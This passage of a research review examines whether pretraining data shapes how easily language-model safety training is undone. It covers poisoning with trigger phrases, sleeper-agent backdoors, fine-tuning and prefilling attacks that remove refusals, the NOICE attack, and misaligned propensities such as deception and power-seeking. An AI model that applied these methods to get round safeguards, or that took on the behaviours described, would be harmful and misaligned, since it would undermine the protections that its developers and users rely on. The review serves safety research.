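The model trained on misalignment text throughout ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one (21% against 34%). The toxicity result was similar, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that early exposure makes the behaviour easier for post-training to target. But adding the misalignment text late left both models more misaligned than the unfiltered one after post-training. If exposure helps, the benefit seems to depend on when it happens.

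The reversal also comes from a single training run, in which the model's misalignment fell substantially over the first 2,000 steps of midtraining. This fall is unexplained, since midtraining contained the same proportion of misalignment text as before and the team found no obvious error in their set-up. The model's final base score of 51% is what guessing would produce. The late additions are clearer evidence that misalignment text can change a model's choices, since their scores of 67% and 74% are well above chance.

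Neither the amount nor the overall share of misalignment text predicts these results. The model trained on such text throughout received about 5.5 billion tokens of it, eleven times as many as the other two, but was the least misaligned of the three before and after post-training.

The content of the documents mattered too. In place of the scenario documents, the team tried adding 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion. The scenario documents reduced misalignment much more, with fewer tokens. They resembled the test questions more closely and described AI behaviour without much plot or scenery. A count of favourable mentions of AI in the two corpora would have wrongly predicted that the fiction would reduce misalignment more.

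On 1,503 questions that had no matching documents, adding alignment text throughout still lowered misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, so closeness to the questions isn't the whole explanation. Adding misalignment text throughout left misaligned choices at 40%.

Post-training did not directly target the behaviours tested, which included deception and power-seeking. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic text. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how pretraining tendencies carry through general post-training than of how well they withstand training aimed at them.

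### Compliance with harmful requests

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied compliance with harmful requests, which is closer to what safety training usually targets. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it, and gave all the models the same instruction and refusal training. They then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems and measured how often the models complied.

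| Pretraining text | Compliance after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with context and warnings | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals written in response to the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |

This is close to a fair test of how quickly a behaviour returns, because Maini and colleagues report that all the models almost never complied before the maths fine-tuning. But they also report that the standard model's compliance nearly quadrupled, which would mean it started at about 10%, so the starting points may not have been quite equal.

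Removing harmful text from the pretraining data did not make compliance with harmful requests slower to return, and may have made it quicker. The difference is only five percentage points, and keeping only the safest text also discards a lot of ordinary factual material. Still, if the ease of undoing safety training depended on the amount of harmful text in pretraining, removing that text should have clearly slowed the return of compliance.

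The other rows vary how often the corpus includes a good response to harmful content. More of these responses led to better results, which suggests that the frequency account may work for safe behaviour even where it fails for harmful behaviour. The team also taught some models to associate harmful text with a special warning tag, then used the tag to steer their output. After the maths fine-tuning, models that learned the tag in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for those that learned it only in instruction training. This supports the frequency account for safe behaviour, but pretraining gave the models both more practice with the tag and earlier practice, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

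In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text. They added the rewritten text, refusals and tags from the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never saw the additions was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths, the model that started at 20% was the safest. The model that had the additions from the beginning saw the most safety text but was not the safest in either comparison.

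That changed when the program generating the text used the tags. This method keeps several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to a warning tag. It generally worked best in models that had seen the tags from the beginning, but models that first saw them 20% or 60% of the way through were better at resisting optimised jailbreak prompts.

Timing and amount are hard to separate here, since an earlier start also means more safety text. But Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety text, so amount can't be the whole explanation. They also used a simple classifier to measure how well the networks internally separated harmful from harmless text. The separation was clearest in the models that had safety text from the start, but those models were not the most robust with ordinary generation, so a clearer representation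 may not give better control.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, one standard and one filtered. The filtered model was much more vulnerable than the standard one to prompts containing several examples of compliance with harmful requests. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, rarer behaviour takes more evidence in the prompt to elicit, so this attack should have become harder if filtering had made compliance rarer. Either filtering didn't make compliance rarer, or it weakened the model's ability to recognise the examples as harmful.

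Maini and colleagues also propose that developers publish how often phrases from 14 categories of harm appear per million tokens of a corpus. These figures would be useful if frequency predicted where safety training fails, but the attack results above are totals across categories, so they don't show whether it fails first in the most common ones.

### Count and share in poisoning

In most of these experiments, the count and the share of harmful text rise and fall together, but data poisoning experiments can separate them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained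 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of planted documents, rather than their share of the corpus, therefore predicted whether the attack succeeded.

This makes sense for a trigger phrase, because the model can learn what should follow it only from the planted documents, however large the rest of the corpus is.

A propensity without a trigger should depend on the harmful behaviour's share of the texts about the same situation, rather than on the number of examples. Suppose that a corpus contains 10,000 descriptions of AI systems, half of them hostile. Adding a million recipes would reduce the hostile descriptions' share of the corpus but wouldn't change what the corpus suggests about AI systems. Adding 90,000 friendly descriptions would change it a great deal, although there would still be 5,000 hostile ones. With a trigger, the behaviour's share of the relevant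 texts is always 100%, so only the number of examples can vary.

If this is right, the poisoning result can't be applied directly to toxicity or compliance. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed amount of text is enough to shape how a model behaves as an AI system. Their experiments with adding misalignment text late in training provide weak evidence on this. Two versions used the same 500 million tokens of misalignment text, which made up 1% of the training text during that period in one version and half in the other. Misaligned choices rose from 67% to 74%, a modest difference for a fiftyfold increase in share, and the second version also added the text later in training.

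Souly and colleagues' main result also concerns how models learn a behaviour, not whether safety training can remove it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which *Beyond Safe Data* cites, found that planted triggers can survive safety training. Nobody seems to have varied how many times a trigger is planted and then measured how much safety training it takes to remove it.

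### Do knowledge and propensities respond differently?

Models were hard to teach hazardous biology after it was filtered out of their pretraining data, but filtering out harmful text in general did little for safety or made it worse. O'Brien and colleagues explain these conflicting results by distinguishing precise knowledge, which a filter can remove along with the few documents that contain it, from propensities, which don't depend on such documents. A model may even need to know what harmful behaviour looks like in order to avoid it.

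The clean OLMo model's scores fit this. With no 4chan text in its corpus, it still scored 41.4 on ToxiGen, and making 4chan 10% of the corpus added only 8 points. Many of the prompts are themselves hateful, so a model that continues in the same tone will score badly. By contrast, the biology filter lowered models' scores almost to the level of guessing when the answer options weren't shown.

*Beyond Safe Data* provides a cleaner test, using an artificial world of drugs and health outcomes. Statements that go from a bad outcome to its cause counted as harmful, and all of them were deleted from the pretraining text of a 135-million-parameter model. After safety training, prefilling still got harmful answers 30.6% of the time, and fine-tuning on harmless data brought the rate to 43.2%. The model had learned which drugs cause heart failure from statements about side effects, and how to name drugs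 for a given outcome from harmless examples, so it could combine the two to give a harmful answer.

Removing examples of the harmful behaviour did not stop the attacks. When the researchers also removed the knowledge behind it by deleting every statement about a bad outcome, the attacks almost never worked, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings did worse than deleting them, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. Maini and colleagues found that rewriting helped, but their rewritten web text was much more varied than sentences from a template.

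Some evidence also counts against this explanation. Choosing misaligned actions is a propensity, yet removing text about AI from the pretraining data lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, and from 40% to 22% on the questions without matching documents. Filtering can therefore reduce a propensity, though adding good examples worked much better, and the benefit of filtering had shrunk to 6 percentage points after post-training.

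A slightly different distinction may fit the results better, between behaviours that a model can assemble from text the filter leaves in and behaviours that it can't. A model can learn to comply with requests from nearly every page of instructions on the web, so no practical filter can remove that behaviour. Expectations about how an AI system would treat its successor come from a narrower set of texts, and a filter can remove most of those. The same distinction applies to facts. A model can work out the cause of heart failure in the artificial world from a list of side effects, but it can't work out an arbitrary laboratory protocol from general biology.

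The studies also measured different things. The biology experiments measured how much an attacker had to teach a model that had never learned the subject. Li, Chen and colleagues measured how well suppression worked, and Maini and colleagues measured how much compliance returned after harmless fine-tuning. Some of the apparent conflict could disappear if one team applied all three measurements to both kinds of content in the same models.

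### Steering back

A model that is easier to steer towards politeness might also be easier to steer back towards toxicity. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the network's activity, and an attacker who controls the network can subtract it instead. If low entanglement lets a developer remove toxicity without much other damage, it should also let an attacker restore toxicity without much other damage. An attacker could also leave the steering out, which would return the 4chan model to 49.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 for the clean model.

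Li, Chen and colleagues did not test this. Their preference-trained models would be especially interesting to test, because the change is in the weights and an attacker would need further training to reverse it.

Tice and colleagues trained their models further on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, a substantial amount of harmless material. The models' choices generally stayed where post-training had left them. If the models were elastic in Ji and colleagues' sense, their choices should have drifted back towards those of the base models. The model with misalignment text throughout had plenty of room to drift back, having gone from 51% to 21% in post-training.

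However, none of the four kinds of pretraining text consistently protected the models against harmful fine-tuning. The team trained four of the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. Earlier researchers had found that narrow training of this kind can make a model broadly misaligned, an effect they call emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained with alignment text.

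The models from *Safety Pretraining* show a similar contrast. They held up well when later fine-tuned on maths. But O'Brien and colleagues tested two of them, one filtered and one standard, by fine-tuning them on 3,900 harmful requests with harmful answers, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that deliberate attacks raised compliance with harmful requests above 75% both in a standard model and in the model with all of Maini and colleagues' safety additions. Using the warning tags to choose the output still left compliance above 60%.

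*Beyond Safe Data* also tests a different way of building safety into pretraining. After every passage of about 100 words, the researchers inserted a short verdict on whether the passage was safe. An unsafe verdict ended the text, which taught the model to stop when its own writing became harmful. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with these verdicts and kept using them in later fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained other models to give verdicts only after pretraining. Both versions withstood harmless fine-tuning. Under harmful fine-tuning, the models pretrained with verdicts kept the behaviour much longer than the comparison models, which lost it quickly.

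This is further evidence that safe behaviour lasts longer when a model is trained on it throughout pretraining. But the result depended on the company running the model, which mixed about 30 examples from the model's original fine-tuning data into the attacker's data and started each reply with the marker that opens a verdict. Without those two measures, compliance rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can avoid both measures.

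None of these experiments varies the amount of harmful behaviour in pretraining, suppresses that behaviour to the same level in every model, and then measures how quickly it returns. The 4chan models would be well suited to such an experiment. Researchers could apply preference training to them until all had the same toxicity score, fine-tune them on small amounts of toxic text, and record how fast the scores rose. If the models pretrained on the most 4chan text became toxic again fastest, toxic pretraining would help a company that keeps control of its model and harm one that releases the weights.

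## Fine-tuning studies that leave the pretraining data unchanged

Researchers can also start from one pretrained model and vary only the later training. If two copies of that model then lose different amounts of safety, their shared pretraining text can't explain the difference. Pretraining frequency could still explain why unsafe behavior returns sooner on some topics than on others within a single model, but there is much less evidence on differences between topics.

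### Where safety training acts

Qi and colleagues measured how much safety training changes a model at each position in a reply. They took 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a benchmark covering 11 kinds of harm, and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then fed these answers, token by token, to a safety-trained model and to its base model, and compared what the two predicted next. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

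$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to position $k$, and $v$ runs over every possible next token. Suppose that only two tokens are possible. If the safety-trained model gives the first a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is 2.65 nats. If the probabilities are 60% and 55%, it is 0.005.

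In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Some of this drop may come from the method, since the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer give any model a strong hint about what comes next, however it was trained. But the models' behaviour is also consistent with safety training mainly changing the first few tokens. Starting the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Both models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach them to start one.

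The team then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of HEx-PHI requests it answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The original chat model gave the first tokens of the harmful answers very low probabilities, so the gradients were largest on those tokens and their probabilities changed most.

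Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a similar effect. The chat model tends to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but many datasets go straight to the answer, so training on them again causes large changes at the first tokens. On SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, the rate of harmful answers reached 22.1% after 10 steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suspect that these large early changes disrupt refusals as a side effect.

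### Two remedies

Their first remedy was to train the chat model on 256 "safety recovery" examples, in which a reply begins with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. The success rate of prefilling attacks that started the reply with 40 harmful tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of prompts optimised by computer search fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

The second remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. It multiplies the usual push on each token by

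$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\beta_t$ sets how strictly to protect position $t$. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes a token more likely than it originally was. Once the log probability has risen by 1 nat, the weight is 0.24 if $\beta_t$ is 2, and 0.95 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1. The team used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also used warm-up, which means starting with very small training steps and enlarging them over the first ten.

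The table shows the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning. The "obedient persona" data teach the model that it is an absolutely obedient agent.

| Method | 100 harmful pairs | Obedient persona | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9% | 79.5% | 23.4% |
| Warm-up only | 89.4% | 44.8% | 3.8% |
| Protected first tokens, no warm-up | 29.1% | 69.6% | 23.1% |
| Protected first tokens and warm-up | 4.6% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
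| Ordinary fine-tuning, after recovery examples | 55.2% | 53.9% | 2.1% |

Protecting the first tokens clearly works for the harmful pairs. Weak protection at every position left the rate of harmful answers at 86.2%, while strong protection at every position kept the model safe but stopped it from learning school maths. But for SAMSum, warm-up alone does almost as well as the full method, so that result is weak evidence that the first tokens need special protection. The constraint also has to be applied by whoever runs the fine-tuning, and while a company selling fine-tuning can do this, an attacker with the weights won't.

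The last row fits the shallow-alignment account poorly. If shallowness were the only reason fine-tuning attacks work, a model trained to refuse even 100 tokens into a harmful answer should have held up better than 55.2%. However, Qi and colleagues added the recovery examples to a finished chat model, and including them in safety training from the start might work better.

### Criticism of the few-tokens explanation

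Later work has found that fine-tuning can weaken safety beyond the opening words of a reply. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured whether fine-tuning moved a model's predictions towards those of a deliberately unsafe model. The predictions shifted most for the first few tokens, but also noticeably for some later ones, such as the seventh. Excluding the first five tokens of every reply from training made the model safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, but worse at general tasks, because the start of a harmless answer often contains something the model needs to learn.

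An attack can also leave the opening refusal in place. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes one called NOICE, which trains a model on harmless requests with answers that first refuse and then comply. It gets past defences that protect only the first tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes protecting the 50 vocabulary tokens whose probabilities differ most between the safety-trained and base models, regardless of position.

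Two other papers accept that current safety training is shallow but attribute this to how developers do it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the shallowness to the way models generate each token from the ones before, and argues that the resulting weakness extends beyond attacks on the opening of a response. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before committing to a reply, and the changes made by safety training then peak around that decision rather than at the first token.

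### A model's own answers

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the damage depends on the content of the fine-tuning data or whether any fine-tuning causes it. They used 14,624 questions each from Dolly and Alpaca, two general instruction datasets. They fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.2 1B on the answers supplied with the questions and another on answers the model had written itself. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the models on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench.

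Models trained on their own answers complied with far fewer unsafe requests than models trained on the supplied answers. With the Dolly questions, their safety improved after one pass through the data but ended slightly worse than at the start. People wrote Dolly's supplied answers and an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, although the team describes both sets as human-written. The important difference seems to be that the supplied answers came from elsewhere, whether from people or another model.

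There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. If a model's answers are random draws from its own probabilities, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0,$$

so at first the training pushes the weights in no consistent direction. Training on a model's own answers is therefore close to not training it at all. The result shows that the mechanics of fine-tuning do little harm by themselves, but it doesn't identify what in the other answers does the damage. It could be their opening words, as Qi and colleagues suspect, or their style, or their content.

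It is also unclear which model Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned, because they call it instruction-tuned but link to Meta's base release. If they used the base model, some of the rise in compliance may come from the model learning to follow instructions rather than losing its safety training.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in the opposite direction. Safety training on a model's own current outputs balanced safety and reasoning ability better than training on another model's outputs.

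### Similarity between safety data and later data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, varied the safety training. They trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B on general conversations plus refusals from a pool of 7,774 safety examples. For each later task, they chose the safety examples most or least similar to the task's data, judging similarity by the model's internal activity at the end of each example. They then fine-tuned the models on the task.

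The table shows the share of unsafe answers on HEx-PHI for models trained with 5,000 safety examples. The starting scores are averages over the four tasks.

| Later data | 7B, most similar | 7B, least similar | 13B, most similar | 13B, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 7.0% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| 100 harmless requests for lists | 74.3% | 71.7% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| 100 harmful pairs | 67.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 76.3% |
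| Alpaca | 44.7% | 39.7% | 52.8% | 48.7% |
| SAMSum | 39.0% | 35.7% | 80.3% | 70.0% |

Models with less similar safety data ended up safer in every comparison but one. The paper's headline gap of 10.33 points matches the 13B result on SAMSum. But the 13B models already differed by about 6 points before the later fine-tuning, so less than half of that gap can come from a difference in durability. The 7B models started with nearly equal scores, and after fine-tuning on harmless data, those with less similar safety data were 3 to 5 points safer. With about 300 test requests, each score has a sampling error of nearly 3 points, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single gap.

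The amount of safety data made a larger difference to the final scores, mostly because it changed the scores before fine-tuning on SAMSum. With all 7,774 safety examples, the 7B model's unsafe answers rose from 3.3% to 29.7% after that fine-tuning. With only the 1,000 least similar examples, they rose from 21.3% to 47.7%. Both increases were about 26 points, so on this task more safety training reduced harmful answers but didn't make that reduction any harder to undo.

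This resembles the relearning results of Yoon and colleagues, in which forgotten names returned when the new questions had the same form as the unlearned ones. In both cases, the relation between two stages of training after pretraining affects how much returns, though the effect on safety training is much smaller. This also makes failures harder to predict from the pretraining corpus, because the same topic could be well protected against one customer's fine-tuning data and poorly protected against another's.

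### Safety routing

Safety training may mainly control how a model responds to requests it recognizes as harmful, leaving the recognition itself intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the link between recognition and response "routing" and argues that fine-tuning on harmless data breaks it.

Training all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-tuned version on 100 Alpaca examples raised its share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra refusal training on about 10,000 examples first lowered Llama's share to 0%, but training on the same 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 59.6%.

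The damage was easy to repair. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%, and starting each reply with "I'm sorry", without further training, cut it from 59.6% to 2.1%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still had information about which requests are harmful, since a model can't learn that from two words. The prefix test alone is weak evidence for this, because the refusal openings used by Qi and colleagues also made base models look safe. The result from the ten examples is hard to interpret too, because Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice tests of general ability wouldn't show whether the repaired model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

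The team also measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. This sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer after training on the 100 examples, while the sensitivity of answers to science questions rose only 1.2-fold. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad four-option test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, losing almost a third of its lead over random guessing, though the team describes the general damage as mild by comparison. Restricting the training to a small set of added weights (LoRA) kept harmful answers at 2.4% after 100 examples, but they reached 44.8% after 5,000.

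Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide better support for the claim that recognition of harmful requests survives fine-tuning, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained simple classifiers to detect harmful requests from the internal activity of eight chat models, then applied the classifiers unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the last token before the reply, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models that had become less safe, and to 87% in the others.

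The two teams disagree about where in the network the change happens. Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. But activity at the final layer almost completely determines the next token, so copying it should restore refusal wherever the damage began. Cao and colleagues could already see the change halfway through the network in five of their eight models.

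The refusal failures in both studies can be explained without pretraining frequency. If every topic shares one route from recognition to refusal, damage to that route should affect common and rare topics alike.

### Which kinds of harm return first

The topics do not all return together, though the simplest form of the shallow-alignment account also predicts that they should. In that account, the same few refusal words block every topic.

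*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers as the few-tokens work, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning on harmless data. Safety fell more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other HEx-PHI categories, in both models and on every dataset. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) found much the same in two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, after training on reasoning or medical conversations. Safety fell in every category, and most for malware, fraud and political campaigning. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) reports marked increases in harmfulness for adult content, political campaigning, disinformation and phishing, but no significant change for physical harm or illegal activities.

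The 2023 paper offers two explanations. The safety data may have covered some categories better than others, or the categories may have been unevenly represented in the pretraining corpora. The second is the frequency account, and nobody seems to have tested it against the first. Later studies offer hints about the causes, but none of them counts pretraining text:

- Coverage in the safety data has some support from *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which studied WildGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe instead of answering requests. After fine-tuning, its failures on malware rose from 10% to 40%, while categories with no failures at the start changed little. The paper credits better coverage of those categories in WildGuard's training data.
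- The fine-tuning data also matter. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found that training on specialised subjects, such as law or cybersecurity, weakened some subcategories of harm more than others.
- Some of the pattern seems to exist before fine-tuning begins. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that models tend to forget the same safety examples even when the harmful data they are fine-tuned on differ.

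The form of the request could also explain the pattern. Malware is a programming task, and fraud and political campaigning mostly involve writing emails, adverts and speeches. Instruction datasets contain many harmless requests for code and for these kinds of writing, so training on them may teach a model to comply with any request of the same form. Code and these kinds of writing are also common on the web, so this explanation is hard to separate from pretraining frequency.

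Cao and colleagues found little sign that the first requests to get through are those the original model only just refused. The original model's internal harmfulness score was a poor guide to which requests would later succeed, at 0.45 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Researchers could test the frequency account with existing data. Cao and colleagues' models include OLMo 2 13B, whose pretraining and safety data are both public, and the team released its judgements of the models' answers. Researchers could count how often the subject of each harmful request appears in each dataset, then check which count better predicts whether the model complies with the request. With only 288 harmful test requests, the result would be rough, but it would compare the two explanations directly.

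### Whether the base model brings frequency back

Even if safety training fails equally for every topic, pretraining still affects what comes after the refusal is gone. The chance of a harmful answer can be split into two parts:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{harmful content} \mid \text{compliant opening}).$$

On the shallow-alignment account, safety training mostly controls how a response opens and leaves the rest close to what the base model would write. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of a compliant opening from 1% to 80% for every topic, and that after a compliant opening the model gives a usable harmful answer 90% of the time on a common topic and 20% of the time on a rare one. Harmful answers then rise from 0.9% to 72% on the common topic and from 0.2% to 16% on the rare one. Harmful behavior appears to return much faster on the common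 topic, even though the safeguard failed equally on both.

Frequency could therefore produce differences between categories without making any safeguard weaker. The HEx-PHI studies can't rule this out, because they score the harmfulness of the whole answer, which depends on both parts.

There is some evidence that the base model's predictions reappear after the opening of a response. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared three models fine-tuned on telecommunications data with their base models. On unsafe prompts, the fine-tuned models' predictions differed strongly from the base models' for the first few tokens, then quickly converged with them. But this result is an average over prompts, and it doesn't show that common topics produce better answers than rare ones.

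It also doesn't mean that fine-tuning pulls the whole model back towards pretraining, an effect called elasticity. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists elasticity and the few-tokens explanation as separate causes of safety loss. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, 1,600 Alpaca examples raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points, while the same number of maths or medical exam questions usually changed it very little. Elasticity doesn't explain why the choice of harmless data matters so much.

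For hate speech, Fraser and colleagues measured how often a model complies separately from how toxic its replies are. As they fine-tuned Llama on Dolly, it complied with more unsafe requests overall, but its hateful replies hardly became more toxic. In Mistral 7B, both compliance and toxicity rose. Repeating this for each category of harm, and scoring the answers for accuracy and usefulness, would show whether models lose their safeguards sooner on topics that are common in the pretraining data or just give better answers on those topics once the safeguards are gone.

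## What survives inside the network

To test the representation account, researchers have to measure the network's internal activity as well as the model's replies. They can't tell from the replies alone whether a model that has stopped insulting people has lost the ability or has kept it and learned not to use it.

### A thin wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small models to count how often a given letter appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. On that data, a model could get every answer right by counting the a's, which it had learned to do in pretraining, and adding one.

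Models that had rarely counted b in pretraining learned something like this shortcut. They no longer gave the count of a when asked for it, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons (single units of the network) restored the skill. A simple classifier could still recover the count of a from the network's internal activity. The team called the small added change a "wrapper".

They then trained the models to count a again. The skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps when b had made up 10% or 30% of the counting examples in pretraining, and after about 3,000 steps when b had made up only 0.1%. Models that had originally learned to count b instead of a needed at least 4,500 steps.

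The first two figures go against a simple frequency account. Models that saw fewer examples of counting b in pretraining saw more of counting a, so counting a returned more slowly in the models trained on it most. Jain and colleagues explain that a model which could already count b used that skill, and its a-counting was left unchanged. Damage to the old skill therefore depended on how well pretraining had prepared the model for the new task. However, counting a made up at least half of the examples in every version, so the result provides little evidence about rare skills.

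The team also trained story-writing models to stop using plot twists. One of these models and a control that had never seen twists both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the rate was 56% for the first model and 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps, it was 75% for the first model and 81% for the control. Because both models started at the same rate, this is a fair test of whether earlier exposure to twists matters. But almost all the percentages are close to multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from very few stories.

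In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) found clusters of objectionable words in the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B both before and after post-training. This is a weaker hint that traces of pretraining persist. Miyashita doesn't publish the words, and a model could group offensive words together without being inclined to use them.

### Two speeds of forgetting

Jain and colleagues found that larger training steps could do more damage to the underlying skill, so a wrapper isn't the only possible outcome. Luo and colleagues measured how long an unused skill lasts.

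The study used an artificial grammar with 24 symbols. Each sequence starts from a single root symbol. A rule replaces the root with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols, which are the tokens given to the model. Every symbol has six equally likely rules at each level, which are like six ways of saying the same thing. No pair can come from two different symbols, so the tokens determine the whole tree above them.

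After pretraining a 12.6-million-parameter model on this grammar, the team deleted three of each symbol's six rules at every level and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the remaining rules. The fine-tuning did not directly penalise the deleted rules.

The team measured behaviour by the share of deleted rules in the sequences that the model generated, which started at one half. To measure representation, they took a sequence $x$, replaced one kept rule with a deleted rule for the same symbol to get $x'$, and compared the network's internal activity $\hat h$ on the two:

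$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(x')\right],$$

where $d$ is the number of values in $\hat h$, which they had standardised. If $q$ is close to 1, the network still treats the two rules as equivalent.

The deleted rules soon almost vanished from the output, while $q$ stayed close to 1. The model also still predicted the next token almost as well as possible when earlier parts of a sequence contained deleted rules. $q$ fell and these predictions got worse only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

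The two kinds of forgetting also depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. The team used an optimiser, Adam, whose steps are of roughly size $\eta$ however strong the training signal is. If $t$ steps all push a weight in one direction, it moves about $\eta t$. If they push in random directions, they mostly cancel, and it moves about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore

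$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2 .$$

The loss of behaviour followed the first formula and the loss of representation followed the second. With a learning rate ten times smaller, a model would take ten times as many steps to stop using the deleted rules, but a hundred times as many to lose its representations of them. So fine-tuning at a lower learning rate lengthens the period in which a behaviour is gone but easy to restore.

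Two further experiments support the idea that random drift destroys the representations. The first stopped training from pushing down any token that was already 8 nats below the most likely one. The use of deleted rules levelled off, but their representations decayed on the same schedule as before. The second added a pull towards the pretrained weights, which preserved the representations without bringing the behaviour back. Developers often restrain fine-tuning in this way to protect a model's general abilities, and this would presumably also protect whatever they are trying to remove.

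The team also tried to elicit the deleted rules by prompting the model with the first half of sequences that contained them. Below the root, the model continued almost entirely with kept rules. This isn't good evidence that it resists jailbreaks, because the grammar chooses each rule independently, so a deleted rule in the first half didn't make others more likely in the second. Nothing in the data would therefore have led the model to form the kind of badly behaved component that prompts bring out in Wolf and colleagues' theory.

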